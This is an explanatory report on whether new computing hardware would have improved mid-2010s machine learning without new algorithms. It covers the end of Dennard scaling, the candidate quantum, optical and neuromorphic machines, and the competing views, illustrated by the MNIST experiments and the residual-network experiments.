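# Whether new computing hardware would raise machine learning performance without new algorithms

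## What the question asks, and where computing stood in the mid-2010s

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. How well it learns depends on both the learning algorithm (the procedure that turns data into a trained model) and the computer that runs it. Both were changing in the mid-2010s. Neural networks, an old family of learning algorithms, had begun to beat other methods at recognising images and speech, while the silicon chips they ran on were improving more slowly than they had for decades. Physicists and engineers were proposing quantum, optical and brain-inspired machines to replace silicon chips, and AI forecasters had to judge how such machines would affect the field.

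Suppose a computer a thousand times faster than any other had arrived in 2015. Whether it would have made that year's neural networks much better depends on how it was used and which calculations it sped up. A network already trained to label photographs would have labelled them a thousand times faster but made the same mistakes. Researchers who used the computer to train a larger network on more photographs might well have produced one that made fewer mistakes. If the computer was faster only at calculations that neural networks didn't use, those networks would have gained nothing from it until someone devised a learning algorithm based on those calculations.

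### What a neural network computes

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers (for the first layer, perhaps the brightness of each pixel in a photograph) and puts out another list, which the next layer takes in. To get one output number, the computer multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the sum, such as one that replaces negative sums with zero. The unit that produces one output is called an artificial neuron, and the weights are the network's parameters. *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference, and Optimization* (Stroev and Berloff, 2023), a review of computing with light, describes the connections between neurons as a matrix-vector operation. The weights form a table (the matrix), the inputs form a list (the vector), and multiplying the two gives all the layer's weighted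 sums together.

This multiplication accounts for most of the computation in a network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each weight requires one multiplication and one addition, so the weighted sums take about two million FLOP, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The fixed function is evaluated only a thousand times. Doubling the number of inputs and outputs quadruples the arithmetic for the weighted sums but only doubles the number of function evaluations. Many networks that handle images reuse a small set of weights across the whole picture, which changes the count, but the work is still multiplying and adding. A device that did only matrix-vector multiplication could therefore, in principle, do most of a network's work.

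Training sets the weights. The computer starts from random weights, runs an example through the layers and compares the output with the correct answer. It works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. The backward pass needs about two further multiplications of the same size in each layer, one to carry the error back and one to find the changes to the weights, so a training step takes roughly three times as much computation as a plain run. With a million examples and fifty passes through them, training takes about as much computation as 150 million plain runs.

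During inference, a network computes its outputs with its weights fixed. Training adjusts those weights in small, accurate steps, which is how the network acquires its abilities. A new chip that multiplies quickly by fixed weights but cannot make such adjustments may work well for inference but be useless for training.

### What "better performance" can mean

People who asked whether hardware would raise the performance of AI did not always mean the same thing by "performance". They could mean that a system answers faster, uses less money or electricity, makes fewer errors, or handles new tasks. Running a trained network on a faster chip increases its speed and may reduce the money or electricity it uses, but does not change its accuracy or the range of tasks it can handle.

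*Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage 2015) makes much the same distinction, separating the level of a performance from its speed. Miles Brundage, then a researcher at Arizona State University, borrowed the distinction from the psychologist John Carroll's work on human intelligence. He wanted forecasters to state their assumptions about AI progress precisely enough for others to test them. Level includes accuracy and range. The scheme has no separate category for cost, though for a given machine cost mostly depends on speed.

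Brundage also pointed out that the best result on an ordinary consumer computer differs from the best result on the world's largest cluster, and he preferred to speak of "states of the art" in the plural. Anyone who claims that new hardware improves AI therefore has to say which machines they are comparing. Brundage listed the availability of training data as a variable separate from hardware, and a faster computer does not by itself provide more labelled photographs to train on.

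### Direct and indirect gains

Brundage described four connections between hardware and software. The first is that faster hardware "in many cases" raises the level of performance that a given algorithm can reach. His example was deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Faster processors had let researchers train networks with more parameters, on larger data sets, in a reasonable time, and the larger networks solved harder tasks.

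Brundage's second connection runs in the opposite direction, because a large machine stands partly idle until programmers find ways to split a job into parts that many processors can work on at once. He cited DistBelief, a 2012 system for training neural networks on big computing clusters, and Gorila, a 2015 system that did the same for deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error.

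Third, hardware and software can substitute for each other in improving speed, since either a faster computer or a more efficient algorithm can deliver the same answer sooner. Fourth, faster hardware lets researchers run more experiments, and more kinds of experiment, in a given time, so they find better algorithms earlier.

This list leads to a distinction between direct and indirect gains, on which the rest of the argument depends. A direct gain is the improvement from running an unchanged algorithm with more computation, and it covers Brundage's first connection and the hardware half of his third. An indirect gain is the improvement from better algorithms that faster hardware allowed people to find or to use. Brundage's fourth connection covers only finding them, but use belongs here too, because a method can be published years before hardware is fast enough to make it practical. Both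 kinds of gain require parallel software such as DistBelief, and the more a new machine differs from existing ones, the more of that software someone has to write before any gain appears.

This report counts a network as a new algorithm if it arranges its layers differently or uses a different rule for adjusting the weights, but not if it only has more neurons. A learning algorithm includes the model's architecture, so under a stricter definition, doubling the number of neurons could also count as a new algorithm. Brundage did not use that definition, and it would leave almost nothing to count as a direct gain. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since very large networks sometimes fail to train until someone changes the design.

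In 2015, the size of each kind of gain was mostly unknown. Brundage cited one estimate, from Katja Grace's 2013 study of several domains of computing, that algorithmic progress had contributed about 50 to 100 percent as much to improvement as hardware progress. If the two contributions add up, hardware accounts for between half and two thirds of the total. This rough figure does not separate direct from indirect gains, because a better algorithm counts as algorithmic progress even if researchers found it only because they had faster computers. Brundage presented his own four connections as qualitative, and wrote that empirical work was needed to settle the structure and parameters of a model.

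### Why engineers were looking beyond silicon

For about thirty years, chip makers had relied on two trends. Moore's law, named after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues set out in 1974, is the principle that as transistors shrink, a chip of constant size can hold more of them and run them faster without using more power. According to *Thermodynamic Computing* (2019), the popular press conflated the two under Moore's name. In the 2000s, Dennard scaling ended while the number of transistors on a chip kept rising.

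A switching transistor draws power in proportion to CV²F, where C is its capacitance, V the supply voltage and F the clock frequency. Under Dennard's rule, every length shrinks to 0.7 of its former value, capacitance and voltage fall in the same proportion, and frequency rises by a factor of 1/0.7. Each transistor then draws about half the power (0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43) and takes up half the area, so a chip of the same size can hold twice as many without producing more heat.

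Chip makers did not keep to this. According to the electrical engineer Mark Horowitz (2014), voltage in the 1990s fell only at about the square root of the rate at which features shrank, while frequency rose at about the square of that rate. At those rates, each transistor's power stays constant and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every generation. According to *Trends in Processor Architecture* (2018), microprocessors of the early 1990s already had a higher power density than a kitchen hot plate's heating coil, and power density kept rising for about ten more years.

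By then, chipmakers could no longer return to Dennard's rule. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026), a post on the blog The Shape of Code, names two physical limits. Engineers had difficulty lowering the voltage below one volt, and current leaked through the transistor's insulating layer once it was less than seven atoms thick. Clock speeds stalled at a practical ceiling that *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) puts at around 4 GHz and connects with Intel's decision in 2004 to cancel two processors, Tejas and Jayhawk. *Thermodynamic Computing* dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2005, while *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a guide to machine learning for device physicists, dates it to 2006.

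Transistors still kept shrinking, from about 65 nanometres to less than 10 over the following decade, according to *Exponential scaling of neural algorithms* (2017). But a chip that switched all of them at full speed would overheat. One remedy was to leave some of them unpowered at any given moment. Another was to spread the work over several slower processors at lower voltage. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) explains that this saves energy if dividing the work does not add too much overhead.

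Neural networks suited this second remedy unusually well. The weighted sums in a layer don't depend on one another, so a thousand slow arithmetic units can compute a thousand sums side by side. Graphics processors (GPUs), designed to calculate the colours of many pixels at once, work this way. By 2012 researchers had moved their networks onto GPUs, and the results made the case for more hardware look strong. Programs in which each step depends on the one before gained far less from parallel chips.

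Moore's law was weakening too; *Bridging the Band Gap* dates the start of the slowdown to around 2010. Holt (2016), Intel's head of manufacturing, acknowledged in *Moore's Law* that doubts about its future now centred on the difficulty of scaling and on rising cost. The 2015 edition of the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's joint planning document, was the last. Its chapter *More Moore* (ITRS, 2015) states that shrinking transistors alone no longer delivered the gains in speed, density and power that it once had. The chapter's targets for each new generation, every two to three years, included an operating frequency over 30 percent higher at constant energy and less than half the energy for each switching operation. The number of logic gates on a chip was doubling each generation under a fixed power budget, so if the energy for each operation fell by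 only 30 percent instead of half, a chip with twice the gates could run about 70 percent of them at once.

Under these targets, clock speed rises 30 percent a generation and would take about 26 generations to increase a thousandfold, which is more than fifty years even at two years per generation. Doubling the number of transistors every two years would give a thousandfold improvement in twenty years, but only for work that divides well among them. Buyers could also pay for more chips, and after 2012 the computation used in training grew much faster than the chips improved.

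News reports summarized the roadmap more bluntly. MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016) reported that after 2021 it would no longer be economical to make silicon transistors smaller. HPCwire reported that the roadmap's editors objected to claims that Moore's law was dead. The two positions are compatible because manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip by stacking them in layers, a possibility that Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) mentions. A decade later, according to the blog The Shape of Code, shrinking has slowed since about 2014 but did not stop in 2021, and the names of chip generations no longer correspond to the size of anything on the chip. That is one blogger's reading, but it suggests that the forecast was right about the direction and missed only the stopping date.

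### The candidates

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers responded to the slowdown with Rebooting Computing, an initiative to rethink everything from devices to algorithms. The initiative's partnership with the ITRS led to a successor roadmap that, Semiconductor Digest reported, was to cover software as well as devices. The machines under discussion fell into four groups.

- Quantum computers store information in quantum bits, or qubits, and come in two kinds: gate-based machines, which apply a programmable sequence of operations to the qubits, and quantum annealers, which search for low-energy settings of a network of coupled qubits.
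- Optical chips represent numbers by properties of light, such as its intensity, and multiply and add them as the light passes through the chip.
- Brain-inspired, or neuromorphic, chips imitate the structure of nervous systems, in many designs with artificial neurons that exchange brief electrical pulses and stay idle in between.
- In-memory chips carry out the multiplication inside the memory cells that hold the weights, which spares the machine the constant traffic between memory and processor that limits ordinary computers (the "von Neumann bottleneck").

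Many of the optical and in-memory designs are analog. They compute with continuous physical quantities such as light or current, and noise limits their precision.

CMOS is the standard technology of silicon transistors. *Beyond CMOS* (2015), the chapter on possible successors in the last ITRS roadmap, suggests that a new device would not be useful by itself. Any replacement would also need compatible memory, compatible wiring and a system architecture "that can fully utilize the new device", which the chapter lists among the difficult challenges. It might also require data in a form other than ones and zeros, or non-Boolean logic. The chapter describes a nearer prospect, a special-purpose core that sits beside ordinary processors and does one job much more efficiently.

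The four groups differ widely in how closely they match the neural networks of 2015. Optical and in-memory chips are meant to speed up the multiplications that those networks already consist of. Stroev and Berloff consider neural networks nearly ideal for optical hardware, but think optics is unlikely to replace electronics as the universal platform, in part because converting light into electrical signals takes time and a good deal of energy. For an optical or in-memory chip, "a thousand times faster" would mean a thousand times as many multiplications each second. A gate-based quantum computer is meant to solve certain problems in fewer steps, not to do more multiplications per second, and in 2015 it was an open question whether training a neural network was one of those problems.

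## The view that faster computers are enough

One answer was that the learning algorithms of 2015 were already good enough and needed only more computation. Bart Kosko, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California, put this view bluntly in *Thinking Machines = Old Algorithms On Faster Computers* (Kosko, 2015), written after the website Edge asked its contributors what they thought about machines that think. He wrote that the real advance lay in the "number-crunching power of digital computers", and that no fundamentally new algorithm had produced it.

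Kosko's evidence was the age of the two most popular methods. K-means clustering, which sorts unlabelled data into groups by repeating two simple steps, dates from the 1960s or earlier. Backpropagation, or training with the backward pass, got its name in the 1980s but had appeared at least a decade earlier. Only the size of the problems computers could handle had changed. The algorithms consist mainly of additions and multiplications, so Kosko expected them to recognise richer patterns "simply because they add and multiply faster". He allowed that clever tweaks would help too.

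The essay contains no measurements, and its claim depends on how broadly one groups algorithms. Kosko treats k-means and backpropagation as special cases of a single statistical procedure, and concludes that little had changed since a survey Marvin Minsky published in 1961. With groups that broad, hardly any later invention could count as new. He predicts that tomorrow's thinking machines will be "old algorithms running on faster computers". If a new arrangement of layers counts as a new algorithm, he is right about the rule that adjusts the weights, but his case is weaker for the networks themselves. Backpropagation still trains the leading language models of 2026, though most of them use the transformer, an arrangement of layers that dates from 2017.

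Sejnowski (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Make You Smarter*, answered the same question from Edge with a more specific history. Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist at the Salk Institute, recalled that computers in the 1980s could simulate only a few hundred artificial neurons, with a single layer between input and output. Nobody could find out how much a network would improve with size and depth. Thirty years and a millionfold increase in computer power later, networks with up to 12 layers and billions of connections were beating the best other methods at recognising objects. "It is rare for any algorithm to scale this well", he wrote, and he thought harder problems might soon yield. (A millionfold increase in thirty years means a doubling every eighteen months. At Moore's two years per doubling, the increase would have been about 33,000-fold.)

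Sejnowski did not think scale would be enough for everything. In his view, networks that learn from labelled examples were still far from general intelligence because they resemble only the cerebral cortex, which works with many other brain regions to solve complex problems.

*Conversation with an AI Researcher* (Kaufman, 2017) summarises an interview with an unnamed industry researcher who went further, saying that hardware and data were almost the only constraints on progress. The researcher thought that if the hardware and data of 2017 had existed in the mid-1950s, the field would have reached roughly its 2017 state within ten to twenty years. Nobody can test this claim, and even if it is true, it leaves one or two decades of research to do after the machines arrive.

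The researcher's other example was AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players at Go. It seemed to arrive years early only because a company had put far more hardware and engineers on the problem than anyone before. Because the engineers also contributed, AlphaGo shows the effect of hardware less clearly than backpropagation does. The researcher also believed that neglected lines of research catch up quickly once hardware improves. Kaufman observed that this depends on how many of the best research directions the field pursues. If it pursues only a few, a good idea can stay undiscovered however fast computers get.

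### Moravec's version and Sutton's

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had held a similar view since the early 1970s, when he tried to make a computer see in three dimensions and found the laboratory's mainframe far too slow. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that his adviser, John McCarthy, believed existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing.

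Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, claims that AI programs tend to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. At 1 MIPS (million instructions per second) a vision program could follow a white line, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but AI laboratories bought cheaper and cheaper machines, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and long-stalled work on reading, speech and driving began to succeed. Moravec used a comparison with the human retina to estimate that matching the whole brain would take 100 million MIPS, which he expected in home computers before 2030.

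His history includes both direct and indirect gains from faster hardware. At 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Above 100 MIPS, programs that learned typefaces from examples replaced them. Faster machines improved text reading indirectly, by letting researchers switch to a different method.

The economist Robin Hanson raised another difficulty in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He noted that Moravec had drawn his examples from chess, vision, speech and handwriting, which many AI researchers had avoided because those fields seemed limited by processor speed. Most researchers had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much a program knew, and Hanson saw no particular reason to expect progress on those to keep pace with hardware. Moravec replied that these researchers had misjudged their own problems, but he also said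 that human intuition needs "Terabytes of accumulated knowledge" as well as speed.

When Hanson pressed him, Moravec also conceded that if a few researchers suddenly received 100 trillion operations per second, "other bottlenecks would come to the fore". That speed equals 100 million MIPS, his figure for matching the brain, so he did not think a machine as powerful as the brain would be enough if it arrived overnight. In a small model he worked through, 1,000 researchers on ordinary workstations would have the hardware for human-level AI in year 20. If the same budget went to ten researchers with ten supercomputers, they would have it in year 14, but Moravec doubted that ten people could get through the necessary trial and error by then. He thought computing power set the pace of progress while it grew gradually and many people experimented with it.

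Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, later gave the view its best-known general form. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He named search and learning as the two methods that seem to improve without limit as computation grows. In chess, deep search on special hardware beat the world champion in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in human understanding of the game. The same pattern followed in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods that used more computation outperformed methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract.

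In each of these cases the winners used a different algorithm from the losers. Sutton's examples are therefore good evidence that researchers should choose algorithms that can use more computation, but weaker evidence that any algorithm they already have will perform better on a faster machine. Sutton writes that speech recognition advanced once computation was plentiful and researchers had found a way to use it.

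### A plain network on a graphics card

The best experiment supporting this view came from IDSIA, a Swiss AI institute. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. Plain networks, in which every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer, had fallen behind more complicated methods on this test. The team wanted to know whether large, deep networks of this kind failed or whether nobody had trained them for long enough.

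They used backpropagation in its textbook form and ran it on a GPU, which carried out the forward and backward passes 40 times faster than the same computer's ordinary processor. They trained five networks:

| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Test error (%) | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.34 | 0.49 | 23.4 |
| 3 | 3.26 | 0.46 | 44.2 |
| 4 | 6.69 | 0.41 | 66.7 |
| 5 | 12.11 | 0.35 | 114.5 |
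| 9 | 8.86 | 0.44 | 107.7 |

The network with 12.11 million weights misclassified 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error rate of 0.35 percent. The best earlier error rates were 0.39 and 0.40 percent, both from more complex methods. Training took nearly five days, and would have taken about six months at a fortieth of the speed. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that hardware progress "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software", but added that the future belonged to methods that combined the two.

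The record is weak evidence, because the margin over the previous best was four images, which could easily be chance. The comparison among the team's own networks is stronger evidence. From the first row of the table to the fourth, the number of weights grows ninefold and the errors fall from 49 to 35, with the same training rule and supply of images. This gain is direct but modest. The network with nine hidden layers had more weights than the one with four and trained for longer, but it made more errors, so how the team used the computation also mattered.

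The gain is larger over an older plain network, which had one hidden layer of 800 neurons and an error of 0.70 percent (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, 2003). The IDSIA team halved that error, but they changed more than the size of the network. Before every pass through the data, their program rotated or sheared, rescaled and warped all the training images, so the network rarely trained on the same image twice. Simard and his co-authors also warped their images, but did not report combining the warping with the other transformations.

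Simard and colleagues measured the effect of such deformations in 2003. The 800-neuron network had an error of 1.6 percent with the original images, 1.1 percent with simple changes such as rotation, and 0.7 percent with elastic warping, which imitates the small tremors of a writer's hand. Altering the images alone thus removed more than half the errors. They then trained a convolutional network, which reuses weights across the picture, on the warped images and reached 0.4 percent. Seven years later, the IDSIA team's big plain network used a great deal of computation to do about as well as this better-designed network.

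The deformed images are only partial evidence against the hardware explanation. A person had to know how handwriting varies to write the warping program, but a computer then had to produce the images and make enough passes to learn from them. Deforming the whole training set once took 93 seconds on the ordinary processor, and the GPU did it about ten times faster. In this case a faster computer supplied more training data, because a slightly warped 7 is still a 7 and needs no new label.

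In *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) soon moved from plain networks to convolutional ones, which they ran on GPUs. They equalled the 0.35 percent error on MNIST and reported the best published results on two collections of object images. A month later, in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2011) lowered the MNIST error to 0.31 percent by combining several plain networks.

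### Faster processors and larger datasets

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a convolutional network on about 1.2 million hand-labelled photographs from ImageNet. Training took five to six days on two GPUs. They wrote that all their experiments suggested the results would improve if they simply waited for faster GPUs and bigger datasets.

Most people who hold this view say that better performance requires more data as well as faster computers. Sejnowski wrote that the networks of the 1980s had needed much more of both, and that the internet eventually provided the data. Kaufman's researcher mentioned both hardware and data, and Sutton mentions the huge training sets used in modern speech recognition. Simard and colleagues went further, arguing that the quality of a learned system depends primarily on the size and quality of its training set. Kosko is the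 exception, because he treated data mainly as something that faster computers could process.

Suppose the researchers who trained a network on part of ImageNet in 2012 had been given a computer a thousand times faster. ImageNet held about 15 million images, roughly twelve times as many as they had used. Training the same network on all of them, with the same number of passes, would have taken about twelve times the computation. Unless someone had labelled more images, the researchers could have used the remaining factor of about eighty only for larger networks, more passes or altered copies of the same images.

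Games are different because a computer can generate its own examples by playing against itself, and a faster computer generates more of them. Sejnowski describes a backgammon network that Gerald Tesauro of IBM trained this way in 1995, with no information except which side had won.

### What the argument assumes about a new machine

Put together, the argument for the view runs as follows:

1. The available learning algorithms work, and what held them back was a shortage of computation and data.
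2. An unchanged algorithm keeps improving as it gets more of both.
3. Enough data is available, or the computer can generate it.
4. The new machine runs the existing algorithm, and runs it faster.

If all four hold, the new machine raises performance without new algorithms. The history of backpropagation supports the claim that old algorithms had lacked computation, although some deep networks failed to train for other reasons. The IDSIA experiment is evidence that performance keeps improving with network size over a ninefold range, and researchers later fitted formulas to much wider ranges.

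These writers all assume, without defending it, that the new machine can run the existing algorithm. They had little reason to defend this, because by a faster computer they mostly meant a faster conventional chip, which runs existing programs with little or no change. Their argument applies to a quantum or optical machine only if the assumption holds there too.

Even GPUs did not meet this condition at first. Until 2007, as Cireşan and colleagues explain, a programmer who wanted to use one for anything other than graphics had to rewrite the calculation as a series of graphics operations. Researchers had run neural networks this way by 2005, with only modest gains in speed. In 2007 Nvidia introduced CUDA, a general programming language for its GPUs, and the fortyfold speed-up followed within three years. GPUs were an easy case because they are silicon chips that do ordinary arithmetic.

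In 1992 Moravec tried to move a robot's map-building program onto the CM-2, a parallel computer with 4,096 small processors. The program had to keep realigning two grids of data, and the processors spent much of their time passing numbers to one another. He tried half a dozen arrangements but never got more than about 40 million instructions per second (MIPS), compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. In his exchange with Hanson, he wrote that other AI laboratories had the same trouble and that their CM-2s went mostly unused. The speed of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, also depended on the task. Moravec estimated that it was worth 3 million MIPS at chess and about a thousand at anything else.

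Kosko said that networks learn better because computers "add and multiply faster". An optical chip that multiplies faster with light is a faster computer in his sense, provided it is accurate enough for the small adjustments that training requires. A quantum annealer, by contrast, accepts only one kind of problem, so someone must first restate training as a search for low-energy settings.

Kosko's argument gives no reason to expect a gain from a gate-based quantum computer, which is not built to add and multiply faster. Moravec had already explained that the programmer of such a machine has to devise a computation in which the desired answers reinforce one another while the others cancel. He knew of quantum algorithms that did this for factoring numbers and finding encryption keys, but he did not mention one for learning, and he expected humanlike robots to arrive without help from quantum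 computers.

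## The view that the missing part is algorithms

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves applied Moravec's warning about quantum computers to computers in general. They argued in "The Singularity Isn't Near" (MIT Technology Review, 2011) that speed is of little use until someone has worked out what to compute. They were answering the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicted that by 2045 machines would surpass all human capabilities, an event he called the singularity. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post that quotes the essay, gives its central claim that running existing software faster is not enough and that someone also has to write more capable software.

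According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, Allen and Greaves argued that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware. To get the software, researchers must understand the brain in detail, duplicate it, or create something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought a detailed understanding unlikely by 2045, because neuroscience had barely begun and would have to speed up enormously. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy would not be enough to simulate its flight. *Existential risk from AI* reproduces a passage in which they suppose that a singularity "might one day occur", but only after a very long time.

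In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen appeared not to have read his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*. Allen's essay cited only a 2001 piece by Kurzweil, who said the essay left the book's arguments unanswered.

The point about software does not depend on Kurzweil's dates. A faster computer gets the same result from a given procedure, only sooner. For example, a trained network on a faster chip labels photographs more quickly but makes the same mistakes. If a procedure does not produce intelligent behaviour however long it runs, speeding it up will not help. Anyone who disagrees has to show that the procedure gives better results when it runs for longer or on a larger scale, as Sejnowski and Kosko believed neural networks would.

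### Why software is harder to forecast

Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the AI safety institute MIRI, made a milder case in *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013). The writer Vernor Vinge had used hardware trends to predict when AI would arrive, but later noted that the software problem might remain unsolved even when the hardware was ready. Muehlhauser thought AI would probably need fundamental mathematical insights, whose timing nobody can predict. He cited a lecture from the early 1920s in which David Hilbert reportedly predicted that mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis first, then Fermat's last theorem, and would not solve a problem about a power of √2 within his listeners' lifetimes. Rodion Kusmin solved the √2 problem within a few years, Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's theorem in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

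He concluded that nobody should be 70 percent confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70 percent confident that it was more than 100 years away. He conceded that hardware trends might be a better guide if researchers tried to copy a human brain into a computer, because then the software would in a sense already exist.

Muehlhauser's own examples show that software can also improve faster than hardware. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors sped up the solution by a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms by a factor of roughly 43,000. But the output was still a production plan, so the better algorithms raised speed, not the level of performance that Allen and Greaves had in mind.

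Chess supports the opposing view, that faster hardware can improve performance without new algorithms. At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, 43 participants guessed when a program would beat the human champion. One named the right year, 1997, and 29 guessed later or never. Kurzweil predicted the year almost exactly by extending the trend. His method worked because chess programs already used deep search, which played better as computers got faster.

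Michael Jordan, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, gave a mathematical reason to care about algorithms in an interview with Gomes (2014), *Machine-Learning Maestro Michael Jordan on the Delusions of Big Data*. (Jordan later objected to the headline and introduction, but Lee Gomes wrote that Jordan had approved everything else, in a comment under a post by Bob (2014) on Andrew Gelman's blog.) Jordan said that for the largest problems, an algorithm's work should grow no faster than the amount of data. Suppose a computer becomes a thousand times faster. If the work grows in proportion to the data, the computer can handle a thousand times as much data in the same time. If the work grows with the square of the data, it can handle only about 32 times as much, and if with the cube, ten times. If each extra item doubles the work, it can handle only about ten more items.

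Backpropagation does well by this measure, since a pass through twice as many examples takes twice as long. Jordan accepted that it worked and agreed with Kosko that it was old, calling deep learning largely a rebranding of neural networks from the 1980s. But he disagreed with Kosko about how far it would go. He thought it had solved one class of vision problems, such as naming the object in a picture, and left a vast number untouched. In answers that FastML reproduces, he added that most of its successes depended on large amounts of labelled data.

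Jordan and Muehlhauser both doubted that exotic hardware would change this. Jordan thought designers of brain-like chips were merely hoping someone would find useful algorithms for them, and said quantum computing had no real impact on his field. Muehlhauser expected a quantum computer to give dramatic speed-ups only for specific tasks, such as searching an unsorted database.

### Getting deep networks to train

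The best experimental evidence for this view came from four Microsoft researchers who were not part of the argument. They wanted to build better image classifiers, and an obvious way to use a faster computer was to add layers. By 2015 the leading networks on ImageNet had 16 to 30 layers.

Very deep networks often failed to learn at all. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) explained why. If each layer multiplies the signal by a factor β, then L layers multiply it by β to the power L. With a β of one half, the signal shrinks to about a billionth of its original size over 30 layers, and the error signal in the backward pass becomes too weak to adjust the weights. With a β of 2, the signal grows about a billionfold and the calculation fails.

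One remedy was to change the fixed function inside the neuron. Older networks used an S-shaped curve that flattens out for large sums and, in its standard form, never has a slope above one quarter, so the error signal tended to fade on its way back. The rectified linear unit, or rectifier, replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged, so its slope is 1 for every positive sum.

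The other remedy was to choose the random starting weights more carefully. A neuron with more inputs has a more variable sum, so its weights must start smaller to keep the signal about the same size from layer to layer. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio proposed a rule that amounts to giving the weights of a neuron with n inputs a variance (the average of their squares) of 1/n. Their derivation assumed that the neuron passes on its whole sum. A rectifier discards the negative half, so He and colleagues doubled the variance to 2/n. With the older rule, the signal in a network of rectifiers shrinks by a factor of √2 at each layer, or about 33,000 over 30 layers.

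They tested both rules for setting the starting weights on a 30-layer network. With the older rule, learning stalled completely, and spending more computation on further passes through the data made no difference. With the new rule, the network trained. The choice of rule mattered only at great depth, since a 22-layer network trained with either rule and a 14-layer network reached almost the same error with both. At moderate depths, more computation could also get around the problem. Another team had first trained a network with eight convolutional layers and used its weights to start deeper ones, which took extra time.

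The 30-layer network was still less accurate than the 14-layer network it was based on. It misclassified 38.56 percent of the ImageNet validation photographs, compared with 33.82 percent for the 14-layer network.

### A deeper network that learned less

Ten months later He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, isolated this second problem. They trained plain networks of 18 and 34 layers on 1.28 million ImageNet photographs, then trained the same two networks with added shortcut connections. They measured the errors on 50,000 other photographs:

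| Layers | Multiply-and-add steps per image (billions) | Error without shortcuts (%) | Error with shortcuts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1.8 | 27.94 | 27.88 |
| 34 | 3.6 | 28.54 | 25.03 |

The 34-layer plain network used twice as much computation for each image as the 18-layer one and made slightly more errors. It also had a higher error on its training examples throughout training, so overfitting does not explain the result. An overfitted network memorises its training examples, which gives it a low error on them but a high error on new ones.

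A better 34-layer network must also have existed, because anyone could build one by copying the trained 18-layer network and setting the 16 extra layers to pass their inputs through unchanged. It would make the same predictions as the smaller network, so its training error would be no higher. Backpropagation did not find those weights or any others as good. Kaiming He and colleagues tried three times as many training steps and still saw the problem.

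A shortcut connection carries the input x of a pair of layers around them and adds it to their output F(x), so the result is F(x) + x. The two layers have to learn only the difference, or residual, between their input and the output the network needs. If a pair has nothing useful to add, training can push its weights towards zero. In a plain network, the pair would have to learn to reproduce its input exactly, which is harder. The shortcuts in this comparison added no weights and almost no computation.

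Going from 18 to 34 layers raised the error by 0.60 percentage points without shortcuts but lowered it by 2.85 points with them, for the same extra computation. The team's 152-layer network with shortcuts had an error of 21.43 percent. A combination of six such networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition. The six had different depths, and only two had 152 layers.

The researchers found the same pattern on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes. A plain 56-layer network had higher training and test errors than a plain 20-layer one, and a plain 110-layer network got more than 60 percent of the images wrong. With shortcuts, the test error fell from 8.75 percent at 20 layers to 6.43 percent at 110. A 1,202-layer network with shortcuts seems to have overfitted. Its training error was below 0.1 percent, but its test error was 7.93 percent, worse than that of the 110-layer network.

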